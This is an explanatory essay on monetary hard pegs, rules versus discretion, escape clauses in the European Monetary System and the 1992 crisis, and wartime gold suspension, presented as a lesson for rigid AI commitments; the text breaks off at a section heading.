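# Monetary hard pegs as a lesson for rigid AI commitments

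## Why governments bind themselves to a rule

Many governments promise to exchange their money at a fixed price, either for gold or for another country's currency. The fixed price is the currency's parity, and the right to exchange at that price is convertibility. To keep the promise, a government needs reserves, a stock of foreign currency and gold that it can pay out to anyone who hands in domestic money. At the end of 2024, gold made up 25 percent of the reserves of advanced economies and 10 percent of those of emerging and developing economies, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Annual Report 2025 Appendices* (2025). A government devalues when it lowers the parity, so that its money buys less gold or foreign currency than before.

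A government that fixes its exchange rate can usually change it, and people who hold the currency know this. Some governments have therefore deliberately made the rate hard to change. Under a hard peg, a law or treaty sets the rate and provides no ordinary procedure for altering it. This makes the government's promise to keep the rate more credible, meaning that people are more likely to expect the government to keep it and to act on that expectation. They borrow, lend and sign contracts as though the rate will last, but if the peg fails, they have no procedure to fall back on.

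Economists have used formal models since 1977 to study when a promise that is hard to break wins trust. Two centuries of currency history offer evidence on when the same rigidity makes a break more damaging. AI companies, and states that negotiate over AI, face a similar choice about how tightly to bind themselves. Whether the monetary findings apply to them is a matter of inference, so the monetary argument comes first.

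### A plan that stops being the best plan

A rule is a policy fixed in advance that binds later decisions. Discretion means choosing the best policy each period, without regard to earlier promises. For a long time, the case for rules was that policymakers might misjudge how strongly or how quickly their measures would work. That case looked weak if the government was competent. Stanley Fischer's *Rules versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* notes that until 1977 discretion seemed to dominate rules, because a government with discretion could adopt any good policy that a rule would prescribe.

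*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a competent, well-meaning government can do worse under discretion than under a rule. The reason is time inconsistency, which means that the best plan announced today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's goals have changed.

*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) uses patents as an everyday example of why governments commit to rules. A government that wants new products promises inventors a temporary monopoly, since few people would pay for the research without one. Once the invention exists, the research money has been spent and the monopoly only keeps the price up, so the efficient policy is to cancel the patent and let everyone make the product. Inventors can foresee this. If nothing stops the government from cancelling, they don't do the research,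 and the public never gets the product. Most countries deal with this by statute, and the paper describes patent law as a commitment that lets firms invest without fear that the government will take the right away.

Time inconsistency can arise without short-sighted policymakers or a conflict between rulers and ruled. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the entire future at every date, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

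The mathematics for two periods is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the social objective that everyone agrees on. The function X₁ gives the public's first decision and X₂ its second. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. A government planning from the start chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

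By the second period, x₁ is already fixed. The last term, which holds the effect of expected policy on earlier decisions, therefore drops out, and the government solves a different equation. The two solutions agree only if that term is zero, either because people's early decisions do not respond to expected policy or because their response does not affect welfare.

*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the pair's Nobel prize, uses a tax on savings to show how extreme the damage can be when a government cannot commit. Existing savings cannot shrink in response to a tax, so a government with large bills and no way to commit will take all the income from them before it raises taxes on work. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise the whole sum from labor. Everyone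 ends up worse off than if the government had been bound to a moderate tax on savings.

### More inflation and no more jobs

Kydland and Prescott applied the same logic to money. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, then used it to explain why inflation runs higher than anyone wants. The argument is easiest to follow in the version in Maurice Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991), where wages come first.

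Workers and employers agree on money wages for the coming period based on the inflation they expect, and the government acts afterwards. It wants more employment than the market delivers, because income taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the efficient level. Since wages are already set, unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper in real terms, and firms hire more. A small amount of inflation does society very little harm, so the government is tempted to create some.

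But the workers understand the government's position as well as it does, so they ask for wages that already allow for the coming inflation, and the inflation no longer surprises them. If the government then kept prices stable, those high wages would make labor too expensive and employment would fall. It therefore delivers the inflation that people expected, and employment ends up where it would have been anyway. Barro and Gordon find that unemployment is the same at every date as it would be under a binding rule, but inflation is higher.

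Obstfeld's model puts numbers on this and ties it to the exchange rate. In his small economy there is one good with a fixed foreign price, so a fall of 1 percent in the currency is the same thing as 1 percent inflation. Under discretion the government chooses

inflation = λ × (expected inflation + k + u)

Here k is the lasting employment shortfall, measured as the amount of surprise inflation that would close it. The term u is the period's shock to employment, which averages zero and which the government observes only after wages are set. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any gap that the government is willing to close with inflation. A government that dislikes inflation more has a lower λ.

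Workers expect what the government will do on average. Call that x. Then x = λ(x + k), which gives

x = λk/(1 − λ)

If k = 0.0075, inflation is 0.75 percent per period when λ = 0.5 and 6.75 percent when λ = 0.9, nine times as much, though the employment shortfall is identical. The gap arises because expectations and policy raise each other. If workers expected no inflation, the λ = 0.9 government would create 0.675 percent. If they expected 0.675 percent, it would create about 1.28 percent. This continues until inflation reaches 6.75 percent, where the government no longer gains by exceeding what people expect.

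According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the theory implies that policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment get more inflation than others do, but no less unemployment. The Academy also credits the theory with explaining why inflation stayed high in many countries in the 1970s while their governments kept declaring that they would bring it down.

The case for a rule depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the public forecasts policy rationally. Kydland and Prescott called this open to debate but argued that partial predictability is enough. The other is that inflation is costly in itself. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) conceded that economists had not explained those costs very convincingly.

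### What a rigid peg gives up

A government that could fix its exchange rate forever would immediately remove the inflation that the rule is meant to prevent. But it could no longer respond to shocks by letting its currency fall, which can limit the damage when a large shock is causing firms to lay people off.

Obstfeld compares the two losses using the benchmark of an ideal government that can commit to responding only to shocks. For every other arrangement, he calculates how much the standard deviation of the shocks would have to rise before the ideal government was equally badly off. The results below use k = 0.0075.

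| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation under discretion | 0.75% | 6.75% |
| Loss under discretion (floating rate) | 32.3% | 489.5% |
| Loss under a rigid peg | 41.4% | 216.2% |

The rigid peg is worse for the first government and much better for the second. Obstfeld's loss formulas imply that the peg is better when k²/σ² is greater than 1 − λ, where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. This means a government benefits from a peg if the temptation to inflate is large relative to the shocks and the government is inclined to give in to it.

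A real government's λ is hard to determine. Obstfeld imagines a government so committed to fighting inflation that it would accept three years of unemployment 2 points above the natural rate to bring inflation from 1 percent to zero. Its behavior implies a λ of about 0.74 if it faces no employment shortfall, and about 0.50 if the shortfall is 0.01. So even a government that looks strict may be fairly accommodating, and an observer cannot infer λ from its behavior without also knowing the shortfall, k.

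A more serious limit to the comparison is that the peg in the table never breaks. Its only drawback is that the shock goes unanswered, and nobody in the model loses savings or goes bankrupt because a parity they trusted has collapsed.

Obstfeld's ideal rule lets a government move the currency in response to shocks but never out of temptation, and average inflation under it is zero. But outsiders have to be able to tell a response to a shock from a lapse. Bordo and Kydland point out that a rule with many exceptions loses transparency and leaves the public unsure whether the government still means to obey it. Practical rules therefore tend to include few contingencies or only one, such as the war exception that Bordo and Kydland find in the gold standard before 1914. Anyone can check a fixed parity against the day's price, which is a large part of its appeal and explains why governments have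 accepted a rule that the theory ranks below the ideal.

### Making the promise stick

A rule helps only if people believe the government will still follow it when tempted to break it. To convince people, governments have relied on reputation, delegation, and laws or penalties that deter them from breaking the rule.

Reputation is the cheapest, since it needs no new institution. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, the cost to society in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is now inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps. Discretion leads to inflation of b/a. Suppose that people trust a promise of zero inflation. A government that cheats once gains b²/2a today. In the next period people expect the worst, and the government suffers the discretionary outcome, which also costs b²/2a compared with the rule. Since that loss comes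 later, the government discounts it by a factor q, which is less than one. The gain from cheating always exceeds the discounted penalty, so reputation alone cannot sustain zero inflation here. The lowest rate that it can sustain is

(b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

The lowest inflation rate that reputation can sustain is about 5 percent of the discretionary rate for a patient government with a discount factor q of 0.9, and a third of the discretionary rate when q is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall in wartime, so reputation gives the least support in an emergency.

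The result depends on how long the public distrusts a government that has cheated. Longer distrust would deter more cheating, but the theory does not determine how long it lasts, a gap the paper acknowledges. The period cannot be zero, because a government that could regain trust at once would have nothing to lose by cheating. This pattern of trust and punishment also cannot be rational if the game has a known last round.

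Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society delegate monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In Obstfeld's terms, a society with λ = 0.9 appoints someone with λ = 0.5. If the employment shortfall stays the same, inflation drops from 6.75 to 0.75 percent, but the banker offsets half of each shock instead of the nine-tenths society would have offset. Employment therefore swings more widely, which is why Rogoff's ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative central banks*, used his model to estimate that this weight should be almost twice society's own, and lower in economies where output is volatile.

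Delegating monetary policy to an independent, inflation-averse central banker is the remedy with the best record. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom all drew on the theory behind it when they reformed their central banks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies across countries and over time in which independence was associated with lower inflation and no rise in average unemployment. More recently, Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera (2025), in *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation*, note that long-run inflation expectations in advanced economies have stayed anchored through volatile periods. They worry instead that the public may not know how hard a central bank will fight a temporary shock, but in their simulations an inflation-averse delegate comes close to the best possible policy even then. Delegation still depends on the government keeping its promise not to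 dismiss or overrule the banker when the policy starts to hurt.

Governments can also bind themselves through law and exit costs. Kydland and Prescott suggested legislated rules that change only after a delay, as constitutions often do. The delay prevents surprise by giving workers a chance to renegotiate before a new policy takes effect. An exit cost is the loss someone suffers when a commitment is abandoned. A minister who loses office over a devaluation bears it personally. The European system of pegged but adjustable rates that Obstfeld studied presumably made changing parity politically damaging for whoever ordered it. If households and firms have borrowed in foreign currency because they trusted the peg, the whole country bears the cost. Either kind of exit cost can deter a government from leaving a peg, but the second also causes widespread harm if the government has to leave anyway.

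### From floating rates to dollarization

Exchange-rate regimes differ mainly in how much a government must undo before it can change the rate. Under a floating rate, the market sets the currency's price and the government has promised nothing. Under an adjustable peg, the government defends a parity but keeps the right to devalue. There are also mixed forms. A table from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, based on the IMF's 2023 survey, lists Nicaragua and Botswana as having crawling pegs, whose parity moves in small steps, and Morocco as letting its currency vary within a band.

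A currency board is a hard peg under which the authorities may issue domestic money only against foreign reserves. This prevents them from causing surprise inflation by printing money, but it also makes it harder for them to respond to a banking panic. Most countries have a lender of last resort, normally the central bank, which lends to sound banks when depositors all want their money at once and nobody else will help. A central bank that can create money can do this almost without limit, while a currency board can lend only what its spare reserves allow.

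Full dollarization is the most rigid form of hard peg. The IMF's *Full Dollarization* (2000) defines it as a country adopting another country's currency as its own. *The Pros and Cons of Full Dollarization* (Borensztein and Berg, 2000) compares it with a currency board, using Argentina for its estimates where possible. The paper lists lower borrowing costs and closer ties to world markets among the possible gains. But the profit from issuing money goes to the United States, and even a country that starts from a currency board may lose some of its ability to act as lender of last resort. It may also lose what the paper calls the "exit option". A country with a currency board still has its own notes and can devalue them in a severe shock, though doing so causes harm. A dollarized country would first have to create a currency and persuade people to hold it.

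## Escape clauses in the European Monetary System

In March 1979, most members of the European Community linked their currencies in the European Monetary System (EMS), a set of adjustable pegs. Economists came to see these pegs as a rule with an escape clause, a written or implicit provision that permits departure from a rule in exceptional circumstances. A peg that a government adjusts only in response to the worst shocks might do better than either a rigid peg or full discretion, but only if people believe the government won't adjust it at other times. In 1992 and 1993, speculators bet heavily that several governments would not maintain their pegs.

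### How the parities worked

*The Unstable EMS* (Eichengreen and Wyplosz, 1993) describes the System's rules for keeping exchange rates within set bands. Each pair of currencies had a central parity, and the market rate could move up to 2.25 percent above or below it. Some newer members had a temporary band of 6 percent. When a rate reached the edge of its band, the central banks of both countries had to support the weaker currency. The System's founding act set no limit on this support, and a short-term lending facility helped the country with the weak currency pay for its share.

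A government that wanted a new parity needed every other participant to agree to both the change and its size. The members made eleven of these changes, called realignments, between 1979 and January 1987. In March 1981, for example, the Italian lira fell by 6 percent, and in June 1982 the French franc fell by 5.8 percent while the German mark rose by 4.3 percent.

Members needed realignments because prices rose faster in some countries than in others, but investors could use the same gap to predict which currency would fall next. They profited if they moved money from Milan to Frankfurt before a devaluation, and lost little if they moved it too early. France and Italy limited this speculation with capital controls, which are legal restrictions on moving money abroad. As late as 1988, Italy normally prohibited its residents from holding deposit accounts in other countries. Investors eventually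 found ways around the controls, but even a few days' delay gave governments time to negotiate a new parity before their reserves ran out.

According to Eichengreen and Wyplosz, every successful system of pegged rates has had an escape clause of this sort. They add that a government can use the clause without losing credibility only if outsiders can observe the emergency or verify it independently, and the government did not cause it. If only the government can tell whether the emergency is real, people start to expect devaluations in ordinary times as well. The clause then raises interest rates and inflation even in years when nobody uses it.

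### Discretion for the extreme cases

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argued against writing the exceptions into the rule because nobody can describe the most important shocks beforehand. Wars, financial panics and sudden jumps in commodity prices are rare, and each differs from the last. Flood and Isard therefore proposed a simple rule for normal times, full discretion for large and poorly understood shocks, and a fixed penalty for the central bank whenever it overrides the rule.

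Their model shows why this can beat both pure strategies. Let k be the temptation to create surprise inflation, a the weight society puts on stable prices relative to output, and q the probability that the central bank follows the rule. In a simplified version where the rule calls for zero inflation, people expect inflation of k/a under full discretion. Under the mixed strategy they expect

(1 − q)k/(a + q)

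If a = 1 and the bank follows the rule half the time, expected inflation falls to a third of its level under full discretion. It falls by more than half because even when the bank overrides the rule, it inflates less than it would under full discretion. People entered the period expecting less inflation, so the bank has less to accommodate.

How often the rule should apply depends on the temptation relative to the shocks. Flood and Isard work out a case in which shocks of every size up to U, in either direction, are equally likely. The best q then satisfies

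q² + aq = (1 + a)k/U

With a = 1, the rule should hold 20 percent of the time if the temptation is 0.12 times the largest shock, and 80 percent of the time if it is 0.72 times the largest shock. If the temptation is at least as large as the largest shock, the bank should never override the rule.

The penalty for an override has to be severe enough to deter the bank in ordinary times but mild enough to let it act in a crisis. Flood and Isard suggest smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony", but concede that experimenting may be the only way to find the right severity. They also warn that their argument does not support governments that announce a rule and then fail to take it seriously.

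The economist Susanne Lohmann started from Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker and reached a similar arrangement. The government appoints such a banker and can dismiss them, but doing so harms the government. After an ordinary shock, dismissal would do the government more harm than good, so the banker can follow a strict policy. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worthwhile, so the banker gives way to avoid it. Flood and Isard want a central banker who shares society's preferences, since the rule already provides the restraint, whereas Lohmann's banker is stricter than society and yields only under threat of dismissal.

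### Why expected devaluation can cause devaluation

Obstfeld asked whether a system like the EMS could carry out this plan in practice. He added to his model of wages and surprise inflation a personal penalty, c, for a policymaker who devalues, such as a loss of political standing. The penalty has to fall on the policymaker in particular, because a loss shared by the whole country would also discourage devaluation but would not by itself lead the policymaker to the rule that is best for society.

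Suppose workers expect the currency to fall by x on average and the period's employment shock is u. If the government keeps the parity, employment falls short by an amount proportional to x + k + u, where k is the lasting shortfall. If it devalues, it closes a share λ of that gap. Obstfeld's loss formulas imply that it gains enough to justify the personal cost when

αλ(x + k + u)² ≥ c

where α is the weight on employment. The smallest shock that satisfies this condition is the threshold shock. The government ignores anything below it and devalues for anything above it. (Obstfeld's numerical examples rule out increases in the parity, so only bad shocks count.)

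Lowering this threshold lets the government respond to more shocks, but workers then expect more devaluation and ask for higher wages in every period, even those when the parity holds. Obstfeld finds the threshold that best balances these effects for society, then calculates the personal penalty for devaluing that should lead a policymaker with full discretion to choose it.

The calculation works if workers expect the amount of devaluation that goes with the best threshold, but nothing guarantees that they will. When they expect more, they demand higher wages, and a smaller shock is enough to make devaluation worthwhile. Each extra percentage point of expected devaluation lowers the threshold by a full point. A lower threshold makes devaluation more frequent, which can fulfill the workers' expectation. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that the same conditions support several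 outcomes and expectations determine which one occurs.

In Obstfeld's third example, devaluation can be rare or frequent with the same economy, policymaker and personal cost, depending on what workers expect. The lasting shortfall k is 1.5 percent and λ is 0.9. With the personal cost set at its supposedly correct level, the government devalues when the sum of expected devaluation x, the shortfall k and the shock u reaches about 3.42 percent. If workers expect devaluation of 0.48 percent per period, it takes a shock of at least 1.44 percent to reach that level. The chance of this is 13.5 percent, low enough to justify their expectation. If they expect 1.75 percent, a shock of only 0.17 percent is enough, so the chance of devaluation rises to 44.6 percent and the higher expectation also proves correct.

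The table gives all four of Obstfeld's examples. It measures losses against the same ideal government as the earlier table, so a loss of 100 percent is as bad as doubling the size of the shocks that government faces. The probabilities in parentheses follow from the thresholds he reports.

| Example | k | λ | Loss under a rigid peg | Loss at the best outcome (chance of devaluation) | Loss at worse outcomes (chance of devaluation) |
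|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.5 | 41.4% | 25.6% (31%) | none |
| 2 | 0.0075 | 0.9 | 216.2% | 136.5% (35%) | 150.4% (52%) |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.9 | 216.2% | 190.2% (13.5%) | 265.3% (44.6%) |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 100% | 86.7% (13.3%) | 240.2% (83%) and 329.1% (99%) |

In every example, the escape clause's best outcome is better than a rigid peg. Society can count on that outcome only in the first example, where the government has a small employment shortfall and little inclination to accommodate. The worse outcome is still better than a rigid peg in the second example but not in the third, and Obstfeld concludes that a country facing a substantial risk of that third-example outcome might do best to fix its exchange rate irrevocably.

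The fourth example surprised Obstfeld. The government is less accommodating than in the third, yet it faces two bad outcomes, and in the worse one it devalues almost every period. But his count of outcomes may make the more accommodating governments look better than they should. His formulas allow another outcome in the second and third examples, in which workers expect devaluation whatever happens. In the third example, they would expect devaluation of 13.5 percent per period. Even the most favorable shock, which reduces the gap by 3 points, would leave it at 12 percent, far above the 3.42 percent at which the government devalues, so the escape clause would have become full discretion.

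If workers and lenders expect a devaluation that never comes, wages and interest rates are too high for the existing parity, and unemployment rises. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. In 1989 its unemployment rate was 12.0 percent, against a Community average of 9.6 percent, and its three-month interest rates were 12.7 percent, against 7.1 percent in Germany. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt also gave lenders reason to doubt its promises. In a later version of the paper, he added that a switch from one equilibrium to another may look like a sudden speculative attack, in which holders sell a currency en masse because they expect its parity to fall.

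Boinet (2001) points out in *How to avoid self-fulfilling crises* that raising the personal penalty for devaluation, though meant to prevent it, makes it less likely at the good outcome but more likely at the bad one. With a higher penalty, devaluing is worthwhile only when expectations have become even gloomier, so the bad outcome survives in a more severe form.

Boinet would instead let the government decide whether to devalue and let a stricter central banker decide by how much. Workers would then expect smaller devaluations and ask for lower wages. With parameter values from another of Obstfeld's papers, the bad outcome disappears once the banker is slightly stricter than the government, offsetting about 83 percent of any gap instead of 87 percent. The country would still devalue in about a third of periods. The scheme also depends on the government accepting the banker's smaller devaluation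 during a crisis, when it has most reason to want a larger one.

### Automatic devaluation rules

A government can remove the policymaker's judgment by making devaluation automatic. It might announce that it will devalue whenever domestic prices reach a certain level, so that exporters stay competitive. Anyone could verify that condition, but Obstfeld (1988), in *Competitiveness, Realignment, and Speculation*, found that such a rule can cause the inflation it is meant to offset.

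His model assumes free movement of capital, prices that adjust slowly and a central bank that can defend the parity only up to a limit. The economy is sound at the start. If nobody expects trouble, prices never reach the trigger and the parity lasts. But speculators may attack the currency as soon as they learn of the rule. Once the central bank reaches its limit, it lets the currency float. The currency falls, domestic goods become cheaper for foreigners, and the extra demand pushes prices up. When prices reach the trigger, the government fixes the currency at the new, lower parity that the rule prescribes, so the speculators' selling causes the devaluation that makes it profitable.

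Whether this spiral is possible depends on the size of the promised devaluation. If the new parity offsets all of the rise in prices, or more, both outcomes can occur. If it offsets only part of the rise, the spiral cannot start, because the currency would have to rise immediately after the attack to reach its new parity without a sudden jump, and speculators who had just sold it would lose money. Obstfeld saw this as a possible justification for the EMS practice of offsetting only part of past inflation when members realigned.

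Whether a rule creates the spiral also depends on its trigger. A rule tied to lost competitiveness need not create it, because an attack at first makes the country more competitive and so moves it away from the trigger. The self-fulfilling attack also depends on the central bank running out of means to defend the peg. Obstfeld notes that a bank willing and able to buy back the whole money supply would appear to rule out such an attack.

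### Attacks that anticipate and attacks that cause

Before these models, economists explained currency crises mainly by bad policy. In Paul Krugman's 1979 model, a government prints money to cover its budget deficit while promising to hold the exchange rate. People exchange the unwanted money for foreign currency, which drains the government's reserves. Investors foresee that the reserves will run out and don't want to be holding the currency when they do, so they buy up what remains in one rush. The attack determines only when the devaluation happens, because printing money would eventually have exhausted the reserves.

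In a variation on this model, policy can be sound today, but speculators attack because they are certain that the government will loosen it later, perhaps because unemployment is rising. Again, the attack brings forward a collapse of the peg that would have happened anyway.

A self-fulfilling attack requires a government that would hold the parity indefinitely if nobody attacked but would loosen policy if somebody did. Speculators who expect this response can profit from an attack even though reserves are adequate and policy is consistent with the peg. Eichengreen and Wyplosz stress that this account is convincing only if the government has a specific reason to change policy after an attack and not otherwise.

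In December 1991, the European Community's members negotiated the Maastricht treaty, a plan for a single currency. To qualify, a country had to keep its currency within its normal band "without severe tensions" for at least two years. The prospect of joining gave governments a reason to put up with high interest rates and unemployment. An attack that forced a country to devalue might disqualify it, and its government would then have no reason to continue the austerity. The requirement therefore gave speculators grounds to think that the effects of a successful attack would be permanent.

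### Britain leaves on September 16, 1992

By 1992 the members had largely given up the features that had protected the EMS in its first years. They had not devalued since January 1987. A 1987 agreement called for small, more frequent realignments, but governments dropped that part and began to treat parities as permanent. They also abolished most capital controls by 1990 as part of the Community's single-market program. Eichengreen and Wyplosz describe the result as a gamble in which governments gave up the escape clause for extra credibility and hoped that no large shock would arrive.

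West Germany absorbed East Germany in 1990, which was a large shock to the system. German goods had to become more expensive relative to neighboring countries' goods, and the Bundesbank kept interest rates high to contain inflation. The shock met both conditions for using an escape clause, since everyone could see it and no other member had caused it. The Bundesbank argued that the members could realign without damaging confidence, but they kept their parities and so had to match high German interest rates while unemployment was rising at home.

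Britain joined the exchange rate mechanism in October 1990. The pound came under pressure in the summer of 1992, after Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty in June and polls in late August suggested that French voters might do the same. The Bank of England reportedly spent at least $1.3 billion of reserves in August to hold the pound above its floor. In the first week of September it borrowed $14.5 billion in foreign currency to keep defending the pound. The lira fell through its floor despite a discount rate of 15 percent, and Italy devalued on September 14.

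On September 16 the Bank of England reportedly spent as much as $20 billion, half its reserves. It raised its discount rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further increase to 15 percent. Sales of the pound continued, and the government withdrew from the mechanism that evening. Italy left the same night, and Spain devalued by 5 percent.

In principle, a high enough interest rate can defeat any attack by making it too expensive to bet against the currency. But Eichengreen and Wyplosz calculate that an investor who sees a 90 percent chance of a 10 percent devaluation within ten days needs an annual interest rate of 762 percent to stay in the currency, far above the 15 percent to which Britain raised its rate.

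Even such rates are bearable for a few days, but in Britain they would soon have raised household mortgage payments, which followed short-term market rates. If the mortgage rate started at 10 percent, two weeks of market rates at 100 percent would raise the average for the year to 12.8 percent, and three months would raise it to 27.7 percent. A brief defense does not help for long if the attack is self-fulfilling, because speculators have the same reason to attack once rates come down. Sweden, which pegged its currency without belonging to the EMS, raised its overnight rate to 500 percent in September and held its parity. In November, 158 billion kronor left the country in one week, compared with 60 billion in the September crisis, and the central bank gave up the peg.

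After leaving the mechanism, Britain halved its discount rate under the same government and the same Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister). Mortgage lenders welcomed the exit and urged the government not to return. British households owed their mortgages in pounds, so the devaluation did not increase their debts. Argentina, by contrast, had large dollar debts when a run later hit its peg.

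In his comment on the Eichengreen and Wyplosz paper, the economist Rudiger Dornbusch relayed a remark by Lawrence Summers, then a senior US Treasury official, that Britain would have done better to spend $25 billion on roads and bridges than on defending its currency. Dornbusch blamed central bankers for treating exit as unthinkable. They had said that leaving would destroy their whole reputation overnight, which made it very hard for them to consider changing the parity on its merits.

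### Which explanation fits

If weak economic fundamentals caused the crisis, the countries under attack should have had visible problems beforehand. Italy's labor costs had risen by about 20 percent relative to its competitors' since 1988, and its currency was the first to weaken. The evidence for Britain is mixed. The pound had become expensive before Britain joined the mechanism, but relative labor costs had improved since then. Eichengreen and Wyplosz found no significant loss of competitiveness in France or Ireland, and speculators attacked both currencies anyway.

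They also looked at forward exchange rates, the prices at which traders agree today to exchange currencies in a year's time. The forward rate for the pound stayed inside its band even in the days before Italy's devaluation, which suggests that traders were not certain of a large fall. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Britain had the wide band of 6 percent, and a trader could expect the pound to lose several percent and still stay inside it. Forward rates for the French, Irish and Danish currencies did leave their bands after the Danish referendum, though those countries had shown few signs of trouble.

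In February 1993 Eichengreen and Wyplosz sent a questionnaire to 560 European currency traders, of whom 132 replied. Only 22 percent said that before the Danish vote they had expected parities to change, and another 47 percent said they began to expect it just afterwards. Inflation and labor costs did not jump in June 1992, so a slow deterioration in them cannot easily explain this timing. High German interest rates were rated a very important cause by 68 percent of the traders, and British inflation by only 15 percent. About three-quarters said that the fall of some currencies led them to expect others to fall because the markets had "tasted blood". However, the traders were recalling their expectations five months after the crisis of September 1992, and three-quarters of those contacted did not reply.

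It is harder to distinguish a self-fulfilling attack from one that anticipates a change of policy. Britain's immediate interest-rate cut is consistent with both. Without the attack, the government might have kept rates high until Britain qualified for the single currency, or it might have cut them within a year anyway because of the recession. Nobody can observe which it would have done. Eichengreen and Wyplosz accept that the question is open but lean toward the self-fulfilling account. They argue that unemployment was rising and governments were weak across Europe, yet speculators attacked only some currencies, and not every country under attack loosened its policy afterwards.

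That last fact is a problem for their account, since a self-fulfilling attack succeeds only if the government is expected to loosen. Dornbusch raised this objection using the example of Italy, which kept interest rates extremely high after leaving and began reforms that had long seemed impossible. He thought the self-fulfilling explanation might be right for Britain but was wrong for Italy. He also disputed the evidence on competitiveness. In his view, Spain's currency was overvalued by perhaps 15 or 20 percent and its industrial productivity had barely grown between 1987 and 1990, so devaluation was only a matter of time. Robert Solomon, another participant in the discussion, said that Britain too had joined at an unrealistically high rate.

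Eichengreen and Wyplosz themselves mention a further weakness in the treaty mechanism. A country that devalued in 1992 would have been shut out of the single currency only if the union began before the country could rebuild its record. Most observers thought 1997 was the earliest realistic date. That left Britain more than four years to requalify, and a government serious about joining could have continued its austerity.

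In the discussion, Wyplosz agreed that both kinds of model had some explanatory power. Obstfeld's examples suggest why the two may be easier to reconcile than they appear. In his model, an attack can succeed only against some governments. The first example has a single outcome because the employment shortfall is small and the government accommodates only half of any gap. With a larger shortfall or a more accommodating government, the economy becomes vulnerable, and expectations then determine whether and when the parity falls. Recession and high German interest rates could have made Britain vulnerable in this sense without making its exit certain, and the Danish vote could then have changed expectations.

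Most of the countries that stayed in the mechanism had either capital controls or support from the Bundesbank. According to Eichengreen and Wyplosz, every country that devalued in 1992 but stayed in still had capital controls, while the two that left had none. Ireland abolished its controls on January 1, 1993, and devalued later that month. France and Denmark had no controls but kept their parities with massive support from the Bundesbank. The founding act promised unlimited support, but other countries could not count on it because the Bundesbank would have had to create marks to buy their currencies and feared that this would cause inflation in Germany.

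Despite German support for France, a second wave of attacks came in the summer of 1993. In response, the members suspended the narrow bands in August (Higgins 1993, *Was the ERM Crisis Inevitable?*) and let currencies move by 15 percent to either side of their parities. Krugman's model fits the French case badly because France had very little inflation and no clear competitiveness problem. But it was in a deepening recession, and Dornbusch had already recommended that it float the franc and halve its interest rates. Speculators could therefore have been either anticipating a sensible change of policy or provoking one. The wider bands let the franc fall and recover without any change in its parity, so selling it was no longer a nearly riskless bet.

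## Wartime suspension of gold in Britain and the United States, 1797 to 1879

Nineteenth-century governments that promised to exchange their money for gold had an escape clause for major wars. They could stop paying out gold, but people expected them to start again afterwards at the same price. Bordo and Kydland call this a contingent rule, because people understood the conditions for suspension and return in advance. Their two main examples are Britain, which suspended convertibility in 1797 and resumed in 1821, and the United States, which suspended in 1862 and resumed in 1879. By contrast, an EMS member that devalued set a new parity and had no duty to return to the old one, and anyone who had sold the currency in time kept the profit.

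### A rule with one exception

Governments borrow in wartime to spread the cost of a war over later years, because taxes high enough to cover it immediately would discourage people from working when the country most needs them to. But a government in debt is tempted to default, either openly or by letting inflation shrink what it owes, because this saves it from raising taxes to repay. Lenders foresee this. Bordo and Kydland cite a model by Prescott in which a government that cannot commit always defaults, so nobody will buy its bonds and it has to balance its budget every year, even in wartime.

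Under a contingent rule, the government exchanges its money for gold at all times except during a war and a fixed period of adjustment afterwards. While convertibility is suspended, it can pay its bills with inconvertible notes and sell bonds to people who expect repayment in money worth the same amount of gold as before the war. After the war, it has to make the return to gold possible, usually by withdrawing notes and letting prices fall.

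The adjustment period is the same for every war, so a government that chooses to wait beyond e + d has broken the rule. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, also count a return at a lower parity as a breach, because lenders then get back less gold than the government promised.

The promise to restore convertibility at the old price gives people a reason to hold the currency after it falls. Suppose a one-dollar note buys only 80 cents' worth of gold, and people expect full convertibility in four years. Anyone who keeps the note until then gains about 5.7 percent a year in gold. Under a contingent rule, a fall therefore attracts buyers as long as they believe the old price will be restored, whereas in the EMS people sold a currency because they suspected it would fall.

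Because the exception lets a government suspend convertibility in wartime, people who see a war coming pay less for its bonds than they would if it had promised convertibility in all circumstances. Bordo and Kydland presume that easier war finance outweighs this loss.

They favor a single main exception because a longer list would make the rule less transparent. Bordo and Schwartz add that war suits an escape clause better than a banking crisis or a fall in export prices, because outsiders can verify its cause more easily. War is still an imperfect trigger, since governments can start wars. Britain later also developed an exception for banking panics, under its 1844 limit on note issue.

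### Britain, 1797 to 1821

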